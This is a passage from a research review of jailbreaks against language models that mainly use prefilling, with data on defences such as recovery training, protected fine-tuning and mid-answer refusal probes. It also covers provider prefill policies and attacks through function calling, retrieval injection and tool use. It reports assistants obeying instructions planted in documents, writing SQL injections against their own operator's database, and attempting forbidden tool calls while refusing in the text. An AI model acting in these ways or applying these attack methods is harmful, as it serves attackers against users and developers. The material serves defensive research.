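Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, propose that late tokens in a refusal are simply too predictable to teach the model much. A base model that has read the start of a refusal can already complete it. Training adjusts a model most where its predictions are wrong, so nearly all the adjustment goes to the opening words. The researchers assume that, after some position, the base model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. They then prove that the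 gradient of its predictions at those positions, which determines how far training can move them, satisfies:

size of gradient < C × √(2ε)

C limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. If ε is 0.01, the gradient is less than 0.14C. If ε is 0.5, the bound rises to C, and the result no longer implies that late tokens receive weaker training. The researchers measured two Llama models and found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They therefore treat the data as support for a looser version of the assumption, not as confirmation of the theorem's exact conditions.

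### Training a model to recover

All three accounts suggest training the model on situations that normal refusal training leaves out. Qi and colleagues did this with recovery examples, each of which contains a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They mixed these with harmless requests, for which the model had to keep giving its original answers. The loss was:

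0.2 × [−log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log P(original answer | harmless request)]

Half the time k was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to C. The researchers used 256 harmful requests and usually set C to 100 but also tried lower limits.

| Training of Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
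| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| Recovery from up to 5 tokens | 3.0% | 30.6% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| Recovery from up to 25 tokens | 0.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| Recovery from up to 50 tokens | 1.5% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| Recovery from up to 100 tokens | 2.8% | 3.4% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained on prefills of up to five tokens was well protected against prefills of that length but not against prefills of 20 tokens. Training on prefills of up to 100 tokens also gave good protection at 160. It made the model only slightly less useful. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of another model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five other benchmarks changed by no more than 1.3 points.

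Recovery training worked at 100 tokens, which is a reason to favour Lyu and colleagues' explanation over one based on position alone. A refusal deep inside a harmful answer comes as late in the reply as the end of a normal refusal, but the model assigns it a far lower probability. If late positions could not receive a strong training signal, recovery training should not have worked there.

Bach and colleagues developed another training method, which penalises the tokens that the base model favours in harmful answers. It lowered the success rate of prefilling from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. They compared it with recovery training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the two methods left success rates of 0.5% and 0.8%, too close to show that either is better.

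Recovery training protected Llama-2 against some attacks that do not use prefilling. Qi and colleagues found that the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided attack, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench requests. On HEx-PHI, the success rate of an attack that tries many randomness settings and keeps the most harmful answer fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. But an attack that disguises requests as code still succeeded 53.5% of the time, down from 82.5%.

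Other measurements of GCG's success rate against recovery-trained Llama-2 range from 1.6% (Bach and colleagues) to 34.0% (Zhang and colleagues). GCG results can vary greatly between runs. Bach and colleagues measured a 51.0% success rate against the original model, with a standard deviation of 42.9 points. Qi and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each model and averaged the best three runs.

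The protection was also weaker on Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and colleagues tested a recovery-trained version with 500-token prefills, far longer than the original training had covered. It refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the collection, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the ordinary version. Recovery training cut the average success rate of four attacks that change only the prompt from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma, compared with a drop from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama-2. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate with 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%.

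A model that can recover from a long harmful opening may still be vulnerable. Lyu and colleagues report that inserting a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after a long stretch of refusal. An attacker needs prefilling access to do this, but does not have to prevent the initial refusal. Lyu and colleagues conclude that training should teach models to abandon a harmful continuation wherever it begins.

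Newer methods try to base the refusal on reasoning about the request. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment and then a decision to answer or refuse. The KL divergence caused by training was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded afterwards. Overwriting the decision still changed how safe the replies were, so an attacker who can write that part of the output retains some influence. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses training that rewards reasoning about safety, and reports a divergence that stays high throughout replies to harmful requests and low in replies to general requests. As with the earlier measurements, the divergence alone cannot show that the later tokens are safe.

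### Harmful tokens among the top 20

Recovery training makes harmful continuations unlikely, but an attacker may be able to choose unlikely tokens. For example, after a harmful opening, a recovery-trained model might assign a probability of 99% to a token that starts a refusal and 0.01% to one that continues the harmful answer. Ordinary sampling would pick the second token about once in 10,000 tries. But if it is the eighth most likely token, an attacker who can choose from the top 20 can select it immediately.

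*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) showed that an attack it calls rank-assisted prefilling can extract harmful content from recovery-trained models. At each step, the attacker ignores likely refusal tokens and selects a harmful one from the 20 most likely tokens. The attacker therefore has to see how the model ranks its next tokens and dictate which one comes next. Anyone running an open-weight model can do both. On a hosted service, the attack would require both log-probabilities and prefilling, so a provider can block this attack by withholding either feature.

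The proposed remedy, PRESTO, changes the objective of recovery training. The usual loss is low once refusal tokens have nearly all the probability, even if harmful tokens rank next. PRESTO is also meant to match the ranking of the tokens. It does this by penalising the model's attention to the harmful opening, which reduces the opening's influence on the next token.

Across three open-weight models, PRESTO lowered the average StrongREJECT score under this attack by a factor of up to 4.7. That ratio does not show how much harmful help remains, since a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and a fall from 0.94 to 0.20 are both 4.7-fold reductions. Each selection from 20 tokens also adds some information to the answer, so part of what the judge rates as harmful may have come from the person or program making the selections.

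### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Because refusals depend mostly on a response's first few tokens, they are also easy to remove by fine-tuning, as an attacker has little to change. Qi and colleagues' second remedy therefore limits how much customers' fine-tuning can change the model's probabilities for the first five tokens. It is meant for companies that sell fine-tuning and control the training procedure.

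For each token yₜ in a customer's example, let P_new be its probability under the model in training and P_original its probability under the model before fine-tuning, given the same preceding text. The loss is:

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) × log σ(βₜ × log [P_new(yₜ) / P_original(yₜ)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the protection. The effect is to multiply the ordinary training signal for each token by a weight:

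wₜ = 2σ(βₜ × log [P_original(yₜ) / P_new(yₜ)])

At the start of training, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. If training raises a token's probability from 1% to 10%, the weight falls to about 0.02 when β is 2, but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so training soon stops changing the opening but continues to change the rest of the reply.

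Three fine-tuning attacks were tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT. The first trained the model on harmful answers, the second gave it the identity of a fully obedient assistant, and the third taught it to comply with harmful requests only when a secret trigger phrase was present.

| Fine-tuning attack | Llama-2, ordinary loss | Llama-2, protected tokens | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, protected tokens |
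|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Secret trigger, when present | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |

Protecting every token equally worked less well than protecting mainly the first five. With weak protection throughout, training Llama-2 on harmful answers still succeeded 86.2% of the time. Strong protection throughout cut this to 0.5%, but also stopped the model from learning legitimate tasks. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, it answered only 2.1% correctly, compared with 41.7% under the ordinary loss and 37.4% with protection mainly on the first five tokens. On summarisation and database queries, protecting mainly those five tokens lowered scores by less than two points.

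The protection also depended on a gradual start to training. It has no effect until the model begins to change, so the first few steps can do damage. Training Llama-2 on harmful answers had an attack success rate of 4.6% with ten gentler steps at the beginning and 29.1% without them.

This loss does not defend against prefilling, because it preserves the original refusals at the start of a reply without adding any later on. Recovery training helps against prefilling but leaves the model vulnerable to fine-tuning. After training on harmful answers with the ordinary loss, the recovery-trained Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 55.2%. Combining the two methods did not give consistently better results than protecting the first tokens alone. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train with any loss, so neither method can constrain them.

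### Restoring refusals partway through an answer

Zhang and colleagues found a way to restore refusals without retraining. Chat models use special tokens to mark the start of each assistant turn. During refusal training, these tokens come immediately before the model answers or refuses. The researchers inserted these tokens in the middle of a harmful answer, as though a new turn were starting, and the model often refused.

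The Any-Depth Alignment method repeats this check at intervals, for example every 100 tokens. The system makes a temporary copy of the reply, inserts the marker and generates up to 20 more tokens. If the copy contains a refusal, the system stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original.

The researchers could not insert the marker directly through Anthropic's API, so they approximated it by adding a second assistant turn after the prefill. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% on AdvBench with prefills of up to 500 tokens. The rate stayed at 90% or higher on all four collections with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The method depends on how well the developer had already trained the model to refuse. It reduced the average success rate of four prompt attacks from 72.0% to 7.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 98.0% to 60.0% on Ministral-8B.

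A second version reads the model's internal activity at the marker instead of waiting for the model to write a refusal. A linear classifier, called a probe, uses this activity to classify the answer so far as harmful or harmless. On Gemma-2-9B with 500-token prefills, it caught 99.7% to 100% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped 0.4% of answers to harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous. The same classifier was less accurate when it read the activity at the latest word of the answer instead of at the marker.

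The near-perfect scores call for some caution because the probe may partly have learned one model's style. A jailbroken GPT model wrote both the harmful texts used to train the probe and the prefills used to test it. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probe also detected answers that the tested models wrote themselves under prompt attacks. On Gemma, it reduced the average success rate of those attacks from 76.5% to 2.0%. However, these were standard attacks, not designed to evade the probe.

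Either version works only while a provider controls how the model runs, because an attacker with the weights can run it without the checks. Some harmful text may also reach the user before a check stops the answer.

After a 500-token prefill, ordinary Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the requests. When the researchers instead asked the same model whether the text was harmful, it said yes in 95% to 99% of cases. The model could identify the harm, but this did not stop it from continuing, so a successful prefill is poor evidence that a model cannot recognise harmful content. Prefilling may work because training taught the model to act on that recognition at the start of a turn but not in the middle of an answer.

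Attacks that disguise the request may exploit a different weakness. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue from experiments on models' internal workings that refusals often involve little reasoning about why a request is harmful, which leaves models vulnerable to deceptive phrasing. Zhang and colleagues' measurements are compatible with this. The internal activity for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt and became easier to separate as more of the answer appeared. A model may therefore miss the harm in a disguised request at first, detect it while answering, and continue anyway.

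## Prefilling tested on fifty open-weight models

The prefilling experiments described so far each covered only a few models and a narrow range of openings. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (February 2026), by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, tested 50 models with 23 kinds of prefill. The models came from six developers and included versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7.

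The main test used 179 unambiguously harmful requests from ClearHarm, a collection focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, the researchers prepared five variants of each of the 23 strategies, or 115 prefills. An abliterated version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote most of the prefills. None of the strategies was specific to one model.

Two judge models scored each answer without seeing the prefill, so harmful text in the prefill did not count. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated how much the answer would help with the harmful request, and a rating of at least 4 out of 5 counted as a success. Qwen3Guard gave a yes-or-no verdict. Unless otherwise stated, an answer counts as harmful in the results below only if both judges found it harmful.

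### Best strategy and any strategy

Struppek and colleagues reported two attack success rates. Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if variant v of strategy a succeeds on request r, and 0 if it fails. With R requests, the rates are:

best-strategy rate = maxₐ [(1/R) × Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)]

any-strategy rate = (1/R) × Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ S(r, a, v)

The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who uses one strategy throughout and tries its five variants on each request, while the any-strategy rate applies to an attacker who tries all 115 prefills. If one strategy worked on half the requests and another worked on the other half, the best-strategy rate would be 50% and the any-strategy rate would be 100%.

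For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. They split these tries into 23 groups of five and reported both the best group and the result of all 115. This comparison separates the effect of prefilling from the effect of simply asking more often. These are the results for the largest models in the main families:

| Model | Plain requests, best group of five | Plain requests, all 115 tries | Prefills, best strategy | Prefills, any strategy |
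|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning stage left empty | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
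| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 43.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 0.6% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning stage | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

The paper's text puts Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90% under the best strategy, but its detailed results give 87.2%.

Extra tries cannot explain the rise on Kimi-K2-Thinking. Going from five plain tries to 115 added only about one percentage point, while the best prefilling strategy reached 91.6% with five tries. On DeepSeek-R1, however, repeated asking alone got harmful answers to 83.2% of the requests. Prefilling could add at most 17 points, so the small increase does not mean that DeepSeek-R1 resisted it. The 83.2% also depended on the subject matter. On 313 more varied requests from StrongREJECT, 115 plain tries succeeded only 21.7% of the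 time.

Prefilling also helped on the 13 base models among the 50 tested. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the best group of five tries without prefilling succeeded 33.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the best prefilling strategy. A base model may respond to a request with unrelated text, and a prefill shows it what kind of text to write. Some of the improvement on other models may have the same cause rather than come from overcoming refusals.

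### Models that changed places

Among the six recent models that Struppek and colleagues compared most closely, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models gave the fewest harmful answers to plain requests. Kimi did better than GLM-4.7 on plain requests (8.9% harmful answers against 16.2%) but worse under the best prefilling strategy (91.6% against 73.7%). Qwen3-2507 Instruct and Qwen3-Next Thinking had identical results on plain requests, but under the best prefilling strategy their rates were 87.7% and 32.4%.

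Larger models were not generally safer. In the Llama 3.1 Instruct family, the best group of five plain tries succeeded 67.0% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model, 36.3% on the 70-billion one and 23.5% on the 405-billion one. The larger models lost this advantage under the best prefilling strategy, which succeeded between 91% and 94% of the time on all three. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the any-strategy rate rose with size, from 69.8% to 84.4%.

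A smaller study, first released in January 2026, also found that prefilling changed how models ranked. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested three small models on 100 AdvBench requests. All three refused more than 93% of the plain requests, and Qwen3-8B complied least often. But an attacker who tried three simple prefills per request succeeded on 99% of requests with Qwen3-8B, compared with 90% with Llama-3.1-8B and 22% with Gemma-7B.

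The FAR.AI results only partly agree. Qwen3-8B again refused plain requests more often than Llama-3.1-8B, with attack success rates of 17.9% and 67.0% for the best group of five tries. But prefilling did not reverse the order. The best prefilling strategy had a success rate of 68.7% on Qwen3-8B, or 88.8% when the researchers skipped its reasoning stage, and 93.3% on Llama. The two studies used different requests, prefills and judges, any of which could account for the difference. In both studies, a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to its resistance to prefilling.

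Small differences between prefills also mattered. On Qwen3-8B, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis raised the success rate from 61% to 98% by changing only how the opening ended. Struppek and colleagues found that a generic phrase of agreement had an average success rate of 19.6% across six large models, compared with 73.7% for their most successful strategy. A developer who tested a defence only against the generic phrase could greatly overestimate its robustness.

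Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also tried an attack that needs more access and computing power, but it was often less effective than simple prefills. It uses gradients to search for a string to place at the start of the reply. On Llama, one such string reached 71% across many requests, compared with 90% from simple prefills. On Gemma, a string did better than the simple prefills, reaching 31% compared with 22% for the three combined. Searching for strings for the three models took about 119 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while the entire experiment with simple prefills took about seven.

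Dotsinski and Eustratiadis noticed that Gemma often started to comply and then refused, sometimes in the middle of an incoherent passage, which may explain its lower rates. Recovery training is designed to produce the same behaviour.

### Prefilling the reasoning stage

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, with special markers between the two stages. Someone running the model can write the opening of either stage. Struppek and colleagues usually put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. When they did this on DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 reasoning models, the harmful material appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal.

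The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning typically contained organised instructions or working code. This makes sense for open-weight models, because users can read everything the model writes. On a hosted service, the result would depend on whether the provider shows the reasoning.

Removing the reasoning stage made attacks succeed less often on DeepSeek-R1 and more often on GPT-OSS-120B. The attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 over 115 plain tries fell from 83.2% to 14.0% when the researchers closed the stage before it began, so most of the harmful content in its ordinary replies either appeared in the reasoning or depended on it. Leaving the stage empty raised the rate on GPT-OSS-120B from 0.6% to 29.6%, apparently with no other prefill. Whether GPT-OSS refuses seems to depend on its reasoning.

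GPT-OSS-120B showed the same contrast. With the prefill in the reasoning stage, the any-strategy rate was 25.1%, and the model usually explained briefly why it should not help, then refused. With an empty reasoning stage and the prefill at the start of the final answer, the rate was 100%, and it was 99.4% on the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Omitting the reasoning stage entirely worked almost as often but generally produced less detailed answers.

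Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS-120B less capable. It normally solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of school and competition mathematics questions. When its reasoning stage was left empty, almost every prefilling strategy lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average drop was 14.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models kept reasoning after the prefill and lost little or no accuracy on mathematics under most strategies.

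Struppek and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need much reasoning from the model, since many harmful requests depend on factual knowledge. This is plausible for the general questions they tested. It is less convincing for complicated technical tasks, which they did not test, because an attacker would need the model to adapt a procedure or find an error.

An attacker could also avoid most of the accuracy loss by tailoring the prefill. The researchers studied how GPT-OSS began its reasoning on borderline requests outside the test set, then wrote a prefill that imitated those openings. The tailored prefill succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the best general strategy in the reasoning stage. Accuracy fell by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The harmful answers were longer, averaging 2,912 tokens versus 1,754 for general prefills that left the reasoning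 stage empty.

A tailored prefill also raised the success rate against Qwen3-Next Thinking, from 32.4% to 54.8%. Ending the reasoning soon after the prefill raised it to 83.8%. The low rates for both models in the main test were therefore partly due to the general prefills. The researchers say they did little prompt engineering, so even these higher rates are not an upper limit.

### How much the judges disagreed

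Requiring both judges to agree changed some results far more than others:

| Model and test | GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, best prefilling strategy | 96.6% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, best prefilling strategy | 96.6% | 97.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, best prefilling strategy | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, any prefill in the reasoning stage | 40.2% | 84.4% | 25.1% |
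| Qwen3-Next Instruct, 115 plain tries | 11.2% | 69.8% | 7.3% |

Either judge alone would have made Qwen3-Next Thinking look nearly as vulnerable as Kimi. The combined rate is much lower because a request counted as a success only if both judges flagged the same answer, so flags on two different variants did not count. The best strategy could also differ between judges.

Struppek and colleagues treat the combined rate as a conservative lower bound. It protects against errors by an overly suspicious judge, as Qwen3Guard may have been on plain requests to Qwen3-Next Instruct, but it can also leave out real harm that one judge missed. Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent robustness to general prefills therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule, while DeepSeek-R1's vulnerability does not.

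The researchers read some of the answers and found a few errors in both directions, which they did not think affected the overall trends. They did not check whether the harmful instructions were correct, because that would have required expertise in dangerous subjects. They expected most to be largely correct, since the models are generally accurate on harmless questions. This expectation has the least support for GPT-OSS with an empty reasoning stage, because its accuracy on harmless mathematics and science questions fell sharply in that condition.

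### Comparison with models that no longer refuse

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with publicly available abliterated versions of three models. They gave the abliterated models five tries per request without a prefill.

| Model | Any-strategy prefilling, 115 tries | Abliterated version, 5 tries | Share of comparisons won by prefilled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 98.3% | 86.9% |
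| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 97.2% | 91.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 75.4% | 78.2% | 7.8% |

Prefilling and abliteration had similar success rates, but the abliterated models needed far fewer tries. An attacker who wants many answers may prefer to download an abliterated model once, even if prefilling is simpler at first.

For the last column, the researchers selected each method's highest-rated answer to each request, favouring longer ones. They then asked GPT-5.2 which was clearer, more complete and more detailed, and repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. GPT-5.2 usually preferred the prefilled answers on GPT-OSS and the abliterated ones on both Qwen3-Next models. Tailored prefills raised prefilling's share of wins on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 7.8% to 28.5%.

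The researchers describe this comparison as preliminary. They had more prefilled answers to choose from, which favoured prefilling, and the editing may have damaged some of the abliterated models. GPT-5.2 also rated how good the answers looked, without establishing whether they would work. Even so, the results for Qwen3-Next suggest that overcoming a refusal by prefilling does not always give an attacker everything the model could provide.

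### Which providers accept prefills

Hosted services can prevent these attacks by rejecting any request that ends with text in the assistant's turn. In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic used to recommend prefilling to skip introductory remarks, produce structured data and keep Claude in character during role play.

Kien Do, a developer at the security firm Trend Micro, reports that Anthropic withdrew prefilling with Claude 4.6, citing Anthropic's migration guide. User reports are consistent with this. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, includes an error message that the model does not support prefilling. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, the user cormierjohn reports the same error for Claude Opus 4.7 on Databricks, a data platform that resells access to the model.

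Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm the restriction for newer models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have rejected prefills since their launch in June 2026. The October notes for Claude Haiku 5.5 warn that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can now cause an error. Anthropic is gradually retiring the earlier models that accepted prefills. The June notes do not say whether Anthropic made the change for safety reasons.

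According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers also cannot switch off that model's reasoning, whereas anyone running GPT-OSS can leave its reasoning stage empty. Again, Anthropic does not present this restriction as a defence against misuse.

Other providers had different rules when Do tested them:

| Service | Did it accept prefills? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | No |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not for the DeepSeek-R1 and Llama models tested |
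| Google Vertex AI | Yes for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4; no for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, reached through a proxy |
| Common software for running open-weight models | Yes, by default |

OpenAI restricted prefilling partly for safety. An engineer quoted by Do wrote on the company's forum that prefilling was so effective that it got around some of the safety training. But OpenAI's models accepted prefills through Azure, so the restriction on one service did not protect them everywhere.

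Do made 420 attempts on each model, some to obtain malicious code and others to reveal the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions). Where the service accepted prefills, between 0.5% and 15.7% of attempts succeeded. The rate for Qwen3-32B was 3.3%, far below the 81.6% that Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI measured with their best strategy. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the requests were different and Do counted every attempt separately, while Struppek and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of five variants worked.

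The service used to access a model can greatly affect its measured robustness to prefilling. In Do's tests of Llama-3.1-8B through Bedrock, all 420 attempts failed because Bedrock rejected every prefill before it reached the model. When Struppek and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B themselves, at least one prefill worked on 98.3% of requests. Bedrock's rule was an effective safeguard against prefilling by its own customers, but Do's tests could not measure whether Llama had learned to resist prefilling.

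Withdrawing the feature also makes newer closed models harder for outsiders to study. Without special access, they can no longer test whether refusal training has improved or only the API rule has changed. Even when testers have access, a model may detect that someone else wrote part of its reply. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, examines this possibility and warns that it could make prefill-based tests less valid. Do mentions evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 can sometimes detect inserted text, so a refusal after a prefill could be a response to the tampering rather than to the harmful request.

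## Tools, retrieval, long context and visible reasoning

Even when a provider rejects prefills, customers still control much of what the model reads before it replies. In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked features that OpenAI had recently added to the GPT-4 API. Besides fine-tuning, these included function calling, which connects a model to other software, and retrieval, which connects it to documents.

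To use function calling, a developer gives the model a schema, a machine-readable description of each function's name, purpose and inputs. When a function would help with a request, the model writes the inputs, or arguments. The developer's software then runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses in its reply. For retrieval, the service splits uploaded documents into chunks, finds the chunks closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the text the model reads.

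### Attacks on GPT-4's functions and documents

Pelrine and colleagues built an assistant for a fictional food delivery company, with functions for showing the menu, placing orders and checking refunds. When a user asked for the function schemas, the assistant revealed them all. It also called any function with whatever arguments the user gave it, without checking them against the schema.

The assistant also helped attack the company's own system by writing SQL injections, which are inputs designed to make a database run an attacker's commands, and sending them to the ordering function. *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs* (2023), the researchers' plain-language account, includes part of the conversation. The assistant first objected that the test could damage a real database, then went ahead after the user gave an assurance it could not verify. A well-secured database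 might have rejected these inputs, so Pelrine and colleagues advise developers to protect every function a model can call as if it were open to the public.

To test retrieval, the researchers inserted instructions into a Wikipedia article about Hillary Clinton and asked the assistant to summarise it. Depending on the instruction, the assistant wrote a nonsense word, presented neutral facts negatively or reported the opposite of what the article said. The instruction could be anywhere in the article as long as the service retrieved the chunk that contained it. The attack failed if the user asked about a different part of the article.

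Another planted instruction made the assistant call a function for transferring money when the user had asked only for a summary. A warning in the assistant's general instructions stopped this attack, but a similar warning in the function's description did not. Pelrine and colleagues expected that more sophisticated injections could get around the warning in the general instructions.

These demonstrations on a 2023 model show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would have worked, because they did not include success rates over a large set of attempts.

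### Malicious users and planted text

The attacker was the user in the food delivery test, but in the document tests it was a third party who had planted text, and the user was the victim. Refusal training mainly addresses malicious users, because it teaches a model to recognise harmful requests. A user who asks for a summary has not made a harmful request, so the model instead has to determine whether an instruction in the document has any authority.

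*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way these applications put the developer's rules, function schemas, user messages and tool results in the same context window (the text a model can read at once). This weakens the separation between instructions the model should trust and material it should treat only as data.

Pelrine and colleagues also tested whether a malicious user could get harmful text by exploiting the model's trust in functions and documents. They tried a function that labeled every request safe, a function that returned harmful requests for the model to carry out, and a company policy file with instructions to answer everything. All three attacks failed, and the assistant was about as safe as GPT-4 in ordinary chat. Third parties had been able to control the assistant through functions and documents, but in these tests neither helped a user get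 harmful instructions. The researchers recommended repeating the tests on later models, since training a model to use new features could introduce the weakness.

### Harmful text in function arguments

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, obtained harmful text through function arguments, which the model writes before any function runs. Pelrine and colleagues' tests had missed this method because they looked for harmful content in the assistant's final reply. Wu and colleagues defined a function that took the harmful text as its argument, then used an API setting to force the model to call it.

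They tested 50 AdvBench requests with up to five variants of each, and GPT-4 judged the results. They also sent the same text as an ordinary chat message, and with a setting that let the model choose whether to call the function:

| Model | Ordinary chat | Function call optional | Function call forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 2% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 32% | 86% |

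Wu and colleagues suggest that these models received less safety training on function arguments than on chat replies. The Claude and Gemini results support this, because moving the text from chat to an optional function raised the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded less often through the optional function than through chat, so nearly all of the increase came from forcing the call.

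Like prefilling, a forced call prevents the model from starting with an ordinary refusal, but the model can still write a refusal inside the argument. When the researchers added a warning to the end of the function description and told the model to put an apology in the argument if the function was harmful, the success rate fell to zero on all three models and from 100% to 10% on an older version of GPT-4. The models could therefore refuse during a forced call, but usually did not unless prompted.

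This defence is useful only if the provider adds the warning, since an attacker who writes the function description would leave it out. The warning worked better in the function description than at the end of the user's message, where attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded 50% of the time. Wu and colleagues did not report how often the warning made models refuse harmless calls. Pelrine and colleagues had found a warning in the function description insufficient, but they were defending a different model against planted text.

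Missing filters also contributed. Gemini's filter blocked about a third of the requests in two other attacks but none in the function-calling attack, apparently because it did not cover function arguments.

Forcing the function call made this text much more successful, but it did not give attackers as large an advantage over chat. CodeChameleon, an existing attack that needs only chat, reached 92% on GPT-4o and 90% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the function attack with one variant per request reached 80% and 90%. On Gemini, the function attack did better, reaching 58% with one variant compared with 46% for CodeChameleon.

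### Tool use by newer models

These 2024 models are outdated, but in *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found a related weakness in six newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. They gave the models simulated tools for jobs in areas such as medicine, finance and law. Users then tried to obtain protected information, either with jailbreaks or by asking directly. Fixed rules, rather than a judge model, determined whether each tool call was forbidden.

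The researchers call a case a "GAP" when the model attempts a forbidden tool call but refuses in its final reply and reveals no planted personal data. All six models produced such cases. They still occurred 219 times when the developer's instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised and to explain a refusal instead of calling the tools. About 4,500 test runs combined those instructions with an attempt to obtain protected information. If the count covers all of these runs, GAP cases make up around 5% of them.

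A low GAP rate does not necessarily mean that a model is safe, because a model that makes every forbidden call and never refuses has a GAP rate of zero. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore use the share of runs without a forbidden call as their main safety measure. This share varied with the developer's instructions, by 21 percentage points for the most consistent model and 57 points for the least consistent.

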